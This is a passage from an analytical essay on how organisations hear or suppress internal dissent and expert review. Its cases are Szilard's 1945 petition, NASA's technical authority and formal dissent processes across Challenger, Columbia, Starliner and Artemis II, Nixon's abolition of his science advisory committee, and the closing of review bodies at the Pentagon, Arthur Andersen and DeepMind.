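Option 2, the most popular, was also the most ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing a naval base and then repeating the demand for surrender, or exploding a bomb over empty ground where Japanese commanders could see it. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Oak Ridge district for Groves, added the votes for option 2 to those for option 1 and concluded that 61 per cent of the scientists favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. In 1960 U.S. News & World Report added them to the votes for option 3 instead and found 72 per cent in favour of a demonstration first. Both sums are correct, and the 69 people who chose option 2 make up most of each majority. Asking them which kind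 of demonstration they meant would have shown which sum was fairer.

### Szilard's petition

By this time Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, did not expect to stop the bombing. He had already taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, President Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, and failed to persuade him. When the army stopped telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, he guessed that a test was close and decided that the scientists should at least go on record.

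On 3 July 1945, Szilard began circulating a petition that asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It got 59 signatures, but he rewrote it to attract more. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July. It accepts that the United States might use the bomb, but only after it had published detailed peace terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. One list of names shows 70 signers, including Szilard, although other accounts give 67 or 68. Howard Gest, who signed a separate version at Oak Ridge, later went through the archive and counted 67 signatures on that version and about 150 on all versions together (Gest, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*).

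In a covering letter of 4 July, Szilard said he had kept to moral grounds because arguments about expediency would require a full analysis of the post-war situation. He also told his colleagues that, unlike Germans under the Nazis, they could protest without risking life or liberty. The same day, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asking what Szilard had said to him in 1943. Dannen (1995) notes in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* that if Szilard had disclosed secrets, Groves could have charged him with espionage. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness."

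The petition did not circulate at Los Alamos, because Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to pass it round. According to one account that Gest cites, military authorities at Oak Ridge stopped people from collecting signatures because the petition hinted that the bomb was nearly ready.

Colleagues pressed Szilard to use official channels, so on 19 July he gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Nichols. On 25 July, the day the army issued the order to drop the bomb, Nichols sent it to Groves with the poll. He recommended forwarding the papers to Truman "with the proper comments", partly so that scientists with political ideas would keep to official channels. He also claimed that the papers as a whole generally supported the existing plans. Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's on 1 August, and Stimson's assistant put them in a secret file. Szilard had asked that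 the envelope be opened only by someone authorised to open the president's mail. When Gest found it in the archive, it had been torn open and had no receipt stamp.

According to a War Department memo of May 1946, the petition had stopped there because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the scientific panel, and the president was out of the country. Truman was still on his way home from the Potsdam conference when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

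Szilard tried to publish the petition soon afterwards, but Groves had it reclassified as secret. The officer who wrote to tell Szilard could only guess why, and suggested that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed classified until 1957 or 1958. The same file contains two later lists that sort its signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Dannen thinks officials used the lists to retaliate. This is plausible, but the lists alone do not show that anyone lost a job for signing.

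### Whether a duty to reply would have helped

One explanation for these defeats is that nobody with the power to decide had to answer the scientists. This fits the petition best, since the officials who stopped it did not have to reply to Szilard. But even the State Department's later deadline for replies would not have helped him, because the bomb fell 12 working days after he handed over the petition, well before a reply would have been due. Franck's group did get its argument considered, but it was rejected. Gest reports that Truman later told an aide he had thought about a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Gest regretted that the petition never reached the president but did not believe it could have stopped the bombing.

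A kinder explanation is that the forums did their proper job, which was to keep the technical work sound while elected leaders made policy. This fits Neddermeyer's case and, less clearly, the colloquium. It does not fit Chicago, where Compton himself had ordered a poll about how to use the weapon. The War Department's defence was that scientists had been free to comment on "this or any other question relating to the project". If that was true, their remit included policy.

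The project had a faster route for warnings about delay than for objections to using the bomb. Groves later testified that anyone who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly. An objection had to go through Compton, Nichols and Groves, and was filed after 13 days.

Even with a faster route, the scientists would have argued without knowing much about Japan's condition or the plans to invade it. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, knew about both. As a member of the Interim Committee, he dissented from its advice to bomb without warning. He left his post on 1 July and, according to a 1958 article that Gest quotes, obtained an interview with Truman. He argued that the navy had already bottled up Japan and that a full invasion would be unnecessary. Truman assured Bard that he had considered the invasion carefully, and the plans for the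 bomb went ahead.

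## The power to stop a decision: NASA

Ralph Bard knew the war plans and got to see the president, but he could only advise. The US space agency, NASA, has gone further by requiring its critics' signatures for some decisions. It introduced this requirement after losing two space shuttles whose engineers had raised concerns without effect.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, urged NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that freezing overnight temperatures would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the booster joints and cause them to leak. A senior NASA engineer on the conference call said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol could therefore block the launch, but the decision belonged to its managers rather than its engineers. The managers asked for a break, and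 one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then recommended a launch. The officials who gave the final go-ahead never heard about the argument. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

Columbia's engineers had no power to block a decision. On 16 January 2003 insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and the engineers assessing the damage tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit. The head of the mission management team stopped the effort after the people she asked could not tell her who needed the pictures. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it to the managers. The foam had broken the wing's leading edge, and Columbia came apart on its way home on 1 February, killing its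 crew of seven. The accident board found that managers had expected the engineers to prove the shuttle unsafe, when NASA normally asks for proof that it is safe.

### What NASA built after Columbia

The Columbia board recommended an independent engineering authority that would own the technical requirements, have the sole right to waive them, be funded by headquarters, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board had a single body in mind, but NASA gave the job to individuals at several levels, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. These *technical authorities* cover engineering, safety, and health.

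Each NASA programme's managers answer for its cost and timetable. Technical authorities oversee the same work, but according to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), their authority comes from the Administrator, who heads NASA, and their funding does not pass through the programme. Under NASA's rules for space flight programmes, a manager needs the technical authorities' formal concurrence to accept a remaining safety risk. If a technical authority refuses, the manager may still carry on "at risk" while the dispute goes up both chains of command, provided the next level knows. The Administrator makes the final decision.

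The separation is incomplete. In some cases the programme manager has to agree to the appointment of the engineer who will check the programme. That engineer can also manage the project's systems engineering. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* calls this compatible with the principle that nobody may grade their own work, which seems optimistic, since the engineer will sometimes have to review decisions they helped to make.

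In 2018 an internal review recommended narrowing the scope of technical authority. NASA dropped the idea after staff commented on it, and kept the independent funding (NASA, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, 2018).

NASA also opened an Engineering and Safety Center in Virginia in 2003. Its engineers run their own tests and analyses on problems in other programmes. Someone who doubts a programme's calculations can get a second set from the centre, though it cannot stop a flight.

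### How a formal dissent works

Staff who are not technical authorities can file a *formal dissent*, which NASA called a "dissenting opinion" until 2020. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines it as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the dissenter judges to be against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly.

Suppose Tarrant worked on a space capsule instead of a lift, and thought that its thrusters would overheat. She first has to decide whether to make a formal dissent. The training slides in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* give examples of remarks that don't qualify, such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." She needs a sound technical reason, and she has to ask specifically for NASA to record and resolve her objection, because arguing in a meeting doesn't start the process.

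She and the manager she disagrees with then write up the dispute together, setting out the facts they agree on, each side's reasoning and what each recommends. They present it jointly to the next level of management, and managers at least two levels above the original decision must be told. A technical authority guides the case through the process. If Tarrant dislikes the result or how the managers reached it, she can appeal one level at a time, as far as the Administrator.

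Managers judge the case, rather than a panel of specialists as at the NRC, and they may want the flight to go ahead. But the dissenter describes her objection herself instead of leaving it to her manager. If the agreed facts include the full wear record, or in this case the thruster temperatures, the managers judging the case will see them even if a summary sheet leaves them out. However, she has to stand beside the person whose decision she is attacking. A formal dissent doesn't stop a decision by itself, but it takes the question to someone who can.

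### Starliner's two astronauts

NASA pays Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station under its Commercial Crew Program. In June 2024, Boeing's capsule, Starliner, took its first crew, Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams, to the station for a mission planned to last eight to 14 days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed, and for a time it could not move forward or fully control its orientation. The crew and flight controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether the crew could safely return on Starliner.

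Ground tests suggested that a Teflon part inside the thrusters swelled when hot and blocked the propellant. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that engineers still could not tell how much firing would cause a failure. By August Boeing's managers were convinced that the crew could come home in the capsule, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). NASA decided on 24 August to bring it back empty. It landed safely two weeks later, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

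NASA chartered an independent team in February 2025 to find out what had gone wrong. The team finished in November, and NASA released the team's 311-page report, with 61 recommendations, on 19 February 2026. For the part on organisation and culture, the investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers. They named three root causes, all organisational: NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract, Boeing's systems engineering had been inadequate, and the programme had accepted more risk because it wanted two working suppliers.

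The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that the meetings about the capsule's return had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the decision was made at one of them. Some interviewees felt that NASA's engineers had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. The Columbia board had criticised the same reversal of the burden of proof in 2003. One witness told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." The witness presumably meant ignored rather than sacked, because another complained that managers "filtered out or dismissed" input that did not fit the outcome they wanted.

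The investigators reported that the space station programme, the flight operations directorate and the technical authorities felt ignored. They wrote that it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysis before the final decision, in a passage quoted in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026). Staff thought the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and many went quiet. Matters improved after Boeing changed some of its key people.

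Rumours of formal dissents circulated while NASA was deciding whether to bring Starliner home empty. At a briefing ten days before the decision, NASA officials said there was nothing to dissent from because nobody had settled on a plan yet. They later described the decision to bring it home empty as unanimous. If it was, nobody at NASA refused to concur in the end, and the main party that disagreed was Boeing, which stopped appearing at NASA's briefings after late July.

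The interviews took place after everyone knew how the mission had ended and, like the NRC's survey of filers, cannot show how common the experience was. Steve Stich, the programme's manager, said in September 2024 that the discussion had been tense but not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting", while a witness told the investigators that there was yelling. Both may be right, since Roulette (2026) reports that the worst meetings came early in the mission. Jared Isaacman, the Administrator who released the report, had twice flown on a capsule made by Boeing's rival and had little reason to protect his predecessors, but the investigators had finished before he took office.

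### Whether the new rules worked

The technical authorities did not keep the crew off Starliner. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, and tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might run hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk anyway, and if it followed its own rules, the technical authorities agreed.

They may have had too little information. In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), Isaacman wrote that the hands-off contract had left NASA without the knowledge it needed to certify the capsule. An engineer who has a veto but no data is in the same position as the panel that sees only Tarrant's summary sheet, and will probably sign.

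The rules worked better once the capsule was in orbit. In 2003 one manager could end the search for pictures of Columbia's wing. In 2024 the technical authorities and other unhappy groups appealed above the programme and got more analysis, even though the programme's leaders seemed to have decided already. They could do this partly because the programme did not control their jobs or budgets.

Starliner's critics also had an advantage over Columbia's because the crew had another way home. Some of Columbia's managers saw no point in getting pictures of the wing because they believed that nothing could be done if it was damaged. In 2024 NASA could launch the next SpaceX flight with two fewer people and bring Starliner's crew home in the empty seats. Several interviewees thought that the programme's leaders, who had worked on the shuttle, were still reasoning as if they had no choice but to accept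 the risk. Without the spare seats, the critics might well have been overruled. One flight is not enough to show how much the rules contributed to the decision.

The capsule's safe landing without a crew did not show that the critics were wrong, because a thruster on the crew module failed on the way down and left only one to control that axis. The investigators wrote that losing that one too would have killed any crew on board. Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived, but with no margin left.

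The formal dissent process seems to have played little part. People can formally dissent only from a decision that has been made, and the trouble witnesses described came in the weeks before the decision. One witness told investigators there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams", although NASA had had a written process for years. That process may not have seemed to apply, because much of the dispute was with a contractor.

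Fear of punishment does not explain the silence either. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside advisers that Congress set up, called overt reprisal at NASA "exceedingly unlikely" in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and said it had seen no evidence of any. That is consistent with the witness who stopped speaking up, expecting to be ignored. The panel missed much of this at first. It commended NASA's handling of the mission, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* (2025).

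### The Artemis II heat shield

The same winter it published the Starliner report, NASA was deciding whether to send four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II. The heat shield that protects the Orion capsule during re-entry had lost pieces of its charred outer layer on Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022. Engineers found that the material was not porous enough to let hot gas escape, so pressure built up inside and cracked it. NASA chose to keep the same kind of shield for Artemis II and fly a different path through the atmosphere.

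An independent review team examined that choice. Its chair, Paul Hill, said that a couple of members had felt strongly that the shield was not good enough to fly. According to *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, the amount of testing and the openness of NASA's engineers convinced them, and the team agreed its conclusions unanimously after arguing "sentence by sentence". NASA blacked out much of the team's report, so the public could not judge those conclusions.

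Isaacman became Administrator in December 2025 and arranged for NASA's engineers to meet outside experts. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* recounts that these included two former astronauts with heat shield expertise, Charles Camarda and Danny Olivas, who had both expressed concerns. Olivas had served on the review team, so he was not entirely an outsider. The meeting lasted more than three hours, and Isaacman attended much of it, according to Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*. The engineers presented a worst case in which large chunks of the shield came away completely. Isaacman then approved the flight.

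The meeting is fairly well documented because NASA let two reporters attend, but NASA chose them, and the newsletter Moon Monday asked whether that was favouritism. The critics left with different views. Olivas told an interviewer that "this is a deviant heat shield", but still thought the flight was safe (KEYT). Camarda remained opposed and accused NASA of playing Russian roulette with the crew, according to Zimmerman's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*.

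Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and came home safely. The first inspections found much less char loss than on Artemis I, in both quantity and size, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*. In October, NASA (2026) reported that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected. The safe return alone is weak evidence of who was right. Even if the risk of losing the crew had been one in ten, far more than NASA would accept, they would still have had a 90% chance of returning safely. The reduced char loss is better evidence, because NASA had chosen the new path to limit this kind of damage.

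Camarda got a much more courteous hearing than the engineers in the Starliner meetings, who were shouted at or ignored, but most of those engineers got the outcome they wanted and he did not. The outcomes differed mainly because of timing and who could stop the flight. NASA had not yet decided about Starliner when the engineers objected, and several of them had a formal role in the decision. Camarda had no vote, and by the time he met the Administrator, NASA had spent more than a year preparing to fly this shield. It moved the rocket to the launch pad that same month. The hearing could in principle have changed Isaacman's mind, but by then switching to a new shield would have been very disruptive and meant a long delay.

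NASA also had a better answer for Camarda than for Starliner's critics. Its engineers could reproduce the heat shield's damage on the ground and explain it, but they still could not predict when Starliner's thrusters would fail.

### Delay and diluted responsibility

Managers have two good reasons to dislike blocking power. It slows decisions, and it may make each person feel less responsible, because everyone who signs can assume that somebody else checked.

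Suppose three people must approve a flight, and each, working alone, would spot half of all dangerous flaws. If they check independently, a flaw gets past all three 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5³). Now suppose each relaxes because two others are checking too, and spots only a fifth of the flaws. A flaw then gets past all three 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), slightly more often than the 50 per cent for one careful person. Requiring more signatures also stops more sound flights. If each person wrongly refuses one sound flight in ten, the three together stop 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). These figures are invented, but they show why adding a signature helps only if the new person does their own checking, with their own data.

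The Starliner case gives some support to the worry about responsibility. In December 2025 Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said it had been unclear for an "excessive" period who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide. But according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, the panel blamed NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a close call soon after docking, not the number of people who could object. A declaration would have put the agency's safety office in charge of the investigation.

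Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the failure to declare a mishap, and that the programme had at first investigated itself. He has since classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. The panel now wants a rule requiring prompt declarations. The rule would keep the vetoes and make clear who has to decide.

NASA decided to bring Starliner home empty 79 days after it docked. Two astronauts lost their places on the next SpaceX flight to make room for Wilmore and Williams. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, accepted the delay, saying that because he wanted to hear from everyone, "at times we don't move very fast". But the investigators concluded that NASA's leaders had also delayed agreement by letting the quarrelling go on too long. The technical teams complained that they had too little time to examine the data, so a calmer process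 might have been both faster and more thorough.

The launch date kept slipping mostly because work dragged on, rather than because anyone refused to approve a launch. The programme scheduled more than thirty launch attempts, and in the five years before the crewed flight it spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. The investigators thought this was bad for the teams, and Isaacman's letter linked it to schedule pressure and to people making decisions while tired.

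Blocking the crewed flight early might have saved time. Ten thrusters failed on the 2019 flight and three on the 2022 flight, and in Isaacman's account the investigations often stopped before finding the real cause. If somebody with the data had refused to approve a crew until Boeing fixed the thrusters, the 2024 flight would have slipped, perhaps by a year or more. Instead, Boeing and NASA are doing that work after the flight. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported in June that NASA was acting on the investigators' recommendations and had made management changes. Because of further redesign, astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

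## How hosts close or weaken forums

NASA decided against narrowing its technical authorities' role, but other hosts have weakened or closed their forums. Some abolished the forum. Others removed one awkward reviewer from the work, let the forum lapse when they reorganised the unit it belonged to, or kept it open and acted without it. A forum can also collapse in a public row before it has done anything.

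Hosts almost never give criticism as their reason for closing a forum. They say that it costs too much, duplicates another office or does poor work, and any of these can be true. A closure soon after criticism proves little, because a forum that criticises its host every year will always have done so shortly before it closes. More useful questions are whether the stated reason would apply equally to a forum that always agreed with its host, and whether a document or witness connects the closure to something the forum said.

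### A president dismisses his scientists

President Eisenhower brought a group of science advisers into the White House in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), a book by two physicists, traces the history of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) from that point. The committee's 18 members served four-year terms and came to Washington for two days a month. According to the book's *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, the committee and the White House science staff existed mainly to give the president independent advice, as a check on the "sometimes self-serving" recommendations of government agencies.

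The arrangement worked while the president was still making up his mind. Eisenhower turned down an Army plan for missile defences after consulting the committee. Kennedy attacked him for this in the 1960 campaign, but as president he also turned it down after his own advisers explained the problems. By 1967 Congress and the generals were pressing President Johnson to build a system. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, brought the current and former presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors to the White House. All of them argued against it except John Foster, the Pentagon's research director at the time.

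Johnson went ahead with a small system aimed at Chinese missiles. In the speech announcing it, McNamara cited the scientists' unanimous opposition to a larger system aimed at Soviet missiles. He did not mention that all of them except Foster also opposed the small one. Their advice was confidential, so listeners could easily conclude that the scientists supported the plan. A host that controls what its advisers may publish can use their prestige to support a decision they advised against.

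A dispute over a supersonic airliner probably did the committee the most harm. In 1963 President Kennedy had committed the government to paying for the plane, and said that technical failure, poor economics or intolerable sonic booms could justify cancelling it. By the time President Nixon took office in January 1969, the plane's planned weight had grown from 350,000 pounds to 750,000. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 pounds per square foot to thunder at close range, and engineers now expected 3.5 pounds per square foot while the plane accelerated.

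Nixon ordered two reviews of the programme. Senior officials ran one, and its working panels reported unfavourably. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and PSAC member, chaired the other, which recommended ending the development contracts. Nixon kept both reports confidential and announced in September 1969 that the programme would continue.

The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had opposed the plane in writing that March. A year later he told a congressman, "I am a soldier," and supported the president. After DuBridge mentioned the Garwin report in public, congressional committees invited Garwin, the panel's chairman, to testify. Garwin did not think of himself as a soldier, and although the report stayed secret, he gave the committees his own opinion. He told them the plane would produce 125 decibels of airport noise, on the scale used for aircraft, when the requirement for ordinary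 jets was 108. That 17-decibel gap is a fiftyfold difference in sound energy, so one take-off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together.

The Senate voted against funding for the supersonic plane in December 1970, and Congress ended the programme a few months later, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars. Garwin helped defeat the plane as a critic who sat on Nixon's own committee, but *The Supersonic Transport*, the book's chapter on the case, gives the most credit to William Shurcliff, who campaigned against sonic booms from home in his spare time, using only public information.

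Former science advisers also testified against Safeguard, the missile defence system Nixon proposed in March 1969. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, offered to identify independent scientists who disagreed with them, and named eight. A Senate subcommittee invited four. One declined because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified", and the other three supported Safeguard without trying to rebut the critics' technical objections.

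Garwin compared himself to a lawyer with many clients, who may work for one as long as he doesn't use what he learned in confidence from another. Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel (2025) quote this defence sympathetically in *Remembering Richard Garwin*. The comparison is a little generous to him, since a lawyer may not normally act for both sides in the same dispute.

The committee ended after Nixon's campaign for re-election, as Guyford Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation, describes in his memoir, *In War and Peace* (Stever, 2002). In the autumn of 1972 the members met to discuss how to improve the committee's relations with the president, and learned that it was finished. Stever arrived late, as they were leaving, and the physicist Luis Alvarez told him, "We've been fired." On 26 January 1973 Nixon sent Congress a plan to abolish the Office of Science and Technology, which had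 served as the committee's staff.

### Were Nixon's reasons credible?

In his message to Congress, printed in the United States Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973), Nixon said that the White House staff should shrink and that government departments could now manage research themselves. Abolishing the science office and a separate space council would save more than $2 million a year. The saving was real, but the supersonic plane had cost hundreds of times as much. The departments had built up their own scientific staffs, which was a reason to coordinate them less, but they still needed checking. On weapons, Nixon said he would rely mainly on the Defense Department, whose missile plans the committee's members had criticised.

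Some of the organisational case is stronger. Stever calls it simplistic to blame missile defence. Since Kennedy's time the National Security Council had taken over much of the advice on weapons, while the science office had moved on to subjects such as car emissions, where decisions depended more on politics and less on analysis. President Johnson's staff had already begun to lose confidence in the office. Under the new arrangement, Stever would become the science adviser and report through the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who had more direct responsibility for civilian research. A former PSAC member said in Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* that this might even work better.

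There is also fairly direct evidence that criticism mattered. In a 1975 White House memorandum to President Ford, *Re-establishing a Science and Technology Advisory Apparatus*, Vice President Nelson Rockefeller listed "good reasons" for the change, much like Stever's. He also wrote that instead of advising Nixon, the science office "often became his critic." Rockefeller had not worked in the White House when the change was made, so he was reporting what people there believed. Stever, who did take part, told Shultz and the budget director that the government still needed something like PSAC. They answered that this would not happen, and he recalls that PSAC's name was "anathema to the White House".

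The organisational reasons could explain a smaller committee or one with a narrower brief, but not that refusal. Criticism was probably the main reason Nixon got rid of the committee instead of reforming it, although he did so more than three years after the first hearings on Safeguard.

Rockefeller's memo weighed several replacements. It listed as one drawback of an office created by law that only Congress could undo it. Congress created one anyway in 1976, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which still exists. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023) sets out its duties. According to the memo, scientists already agreed that advisers should serve the president and not act as public advocates, so they had given up the right that Garwin claimed.

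The outside committee has no such protection. Its modern equivalent, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, rests on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025. In March 2026 he named the first 13 members, including the heads of Meta and Nvidia and the co-founders of Google and Oracle, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. Only one was an academic, the physicist John Martinis. Under President Biden, 20 of 30 members had belonged to the National Academies, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*. The new members know the technology, but several run companies that could profit from the council's advice. Deborah Stine, who worked for the council under President Obama, said such bodies typically reflect the priorities of the president who appoints them. Appointing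 agreeable members is a less visible way to control a council than abolishing it, and it is harder to object to because someone has to choose the members.

### The Office of Net Assessment

In 1973, the year Nixon's science office closed, the Pentagon opened the Office of Net Assessment, a small review body. Its job was to give the defence secretary independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Andrew Marshall, its founding director, ran it for more than forty years. The office later turned to studying China and wars that might be decades away.

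On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to reassign all staff of its Office of Net Assessment and cancel the office's contracts, according to a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). Officials had 30 days to plan a replacement. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would rebuild the office "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities" and keep resources on the most pressing threats (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025).

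Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed a saving of more than $20 million a year, and Republicans had accused the office of working on projects unrelated to its mission, according to Fox News (2025). A New York Times report, reposted in Joe.My.God.'s *Hegseth Shutters Pentagon Office On Future Wars*, put the cost at $10 million to $20 million for a staff of about a dozen. Since $20 million is about one dollar in 42,500 of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget, cost alone is a weak reason to close the office. But a dozen people do not cost that much to employ, so much of the money presumably went on outside studies, and it is fair to ask whether those were worth buying.

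The evidence that Hegseth was punishing dissent is thinner than in Nixon's case. An opinion piece in The Hill, *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025), alleged that the closure was "vendetta-driven". The public complaints concerned spending and relevance, not a specific assessment that had angered him. Many of the office's defenders also had ties to it. For example, the Dupuy Institute, which published *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025), had done several contracts for Marshall.

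It is not clear what has replaced the office. *Key Officials* (2026), a list by the Pentagon's historians dated June, puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". A copy of Wikipedia's article, kept on Kris Yotam's wiki and dated three months earlier, says that the department restored the office with a smaller budget. The historians are the better authority on whether the old post exists, but both could be right if the work has resumed under another title. Parnell's promise to align the office with the secretary's priorities matters more than its name, because alignment would make the office less useful for telling the secretary what he may have overlooked.

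### Taking one reviewer off the case

A host can keep its forum and still remove a member who causes trouble. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group that advised its auditors on difficult questions. The auditors worked closely with their clients and needed to keep them. The group was freer to be strict, but it had only advisory power.

One of its members, Carl Bass, began objecting in 1999 to the accounting of Enron, an energy company and one of Andersen's largest clients. Enron ran partnerships and special companies off its books. Some of them, called the Raptors, were losing money, and Enron wanted the successful ones to cover the losses of two unsuccessful ones. Bass and a colleague in the group, John Stewart, concluded that Enron still had to treat them separately. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, and his team disregarded this conclusion.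 They later approved another method, which Bass said was not a "substantive fix", according to testimony in Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*.

In 1999 Andersen took Bass off the audit of an Enron subsidiary because Enron found him "too rule-oriented". Enron complained again in March 2001, and Andersen's standards group took him off all Enron matters. Clients are entitled to complain about an adviser who is needlessly rigid, but Bass's job was to say what the rules required.

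The evidence that he lost the role because of his objections is the best in any of these company cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* describes his emails, which a committee of the House of Representatives released, and witnesses testified in court about his removal. The accounts differ only on how far he was moved. The Associated Press reported that he lost his place in the group as well as his work on Enron.

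Andersen did not need to remove anyone else. The group could go on advising on Enron, but its remaining members had seen that a client could choose who reviewed its accounts.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. The standards group had no successor, but in 2002 Congress created an outside regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect audit firms. Although Bass became a hero to many accountants, the Texas board that licenses them revoked his licence for breaking professional standards in his own Enron audits, as Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron* reported. Wayne Shaw, a professor of corporate governance, told the Press Herald that it was unusual to revoke a licence over flawed audits unless the accountant had been complicit or had shown total disregard for the rules. The board's finding concerned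 Bass's own audits and does not invalidate his warnings about other accounts.

### Losing the panel in a reorganisation

Forums often disappear when the host reorganises. OpenAI, for example, has dissolved or reorganised several of its safety teams. These closures are the hardest to interpret, because hosts reorganise for many reasons and may close a forum only incidentally.

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, launched a health division in February 2016. It was already working with a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, on an app called Streams that warned clinicians when a patient's kidneys were failing. Along with the division, DeepMind set up and paid for a panel of independent reviewers. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) had eight members, including the editor of The Lancet and a former member of parliament. It met quarterly and published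 an annual report.

The panel was most concerned about Google, DeepMind's parent. In 2017 it reported that, as far as it could tell, DeepMind did not share its patient data with Google, but that the suspicion would be hard to dispel and could undermine the work, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017). In June 2018 the panel asked DeepMind to be more open about how it meant to make money. According to TechCrunch, it also warned of "excessive monopoly power", because DeepMind was supplying hospitals with both the app and the data system underneath. Dominic King, who worked on the health division, replied in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) that the panel's "robust challenges make us better."

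Five months later, on 13 November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and it emerged that the panel would close. The company said the panel had been a governance structure for a UK entity, and the work was now part of a global effort. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) gave commercial reasons for the move, including Google's size and its new head of health, David Feinberg.

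These reasons are believable. Google had plenty of cause to take over a promising health product without wanting to silence eight part-time reviewers, and a British panel would have been an awkward supervisor for a worldwide business. The timing doesn't suggest otherwise, because the panel published criticism every summer, so any closing date would have come within a year of a report.

But the explanation covers only the global product. British hospitals still used Streams and British patients still supplied its data, so the panel could have gone on reviewing that part. It had spent two years considering what would happen if Google got closer to the data, and it closed just as Google did so, which was a loss to patients whether or not anyone intended it. Julia Powles, an academic critic of the project, called the transfer "an atrocious breach of trust", according to DOTmed. BIIA's *UK AI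 group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* noted that it was unclear at the time whether anyone would continue the panel's work.

### A council that staff rejected

Four months later, on 26 March 2019, Google announced its own outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members would advise on issues such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, presented the council as a complement to the company's internal reviews.

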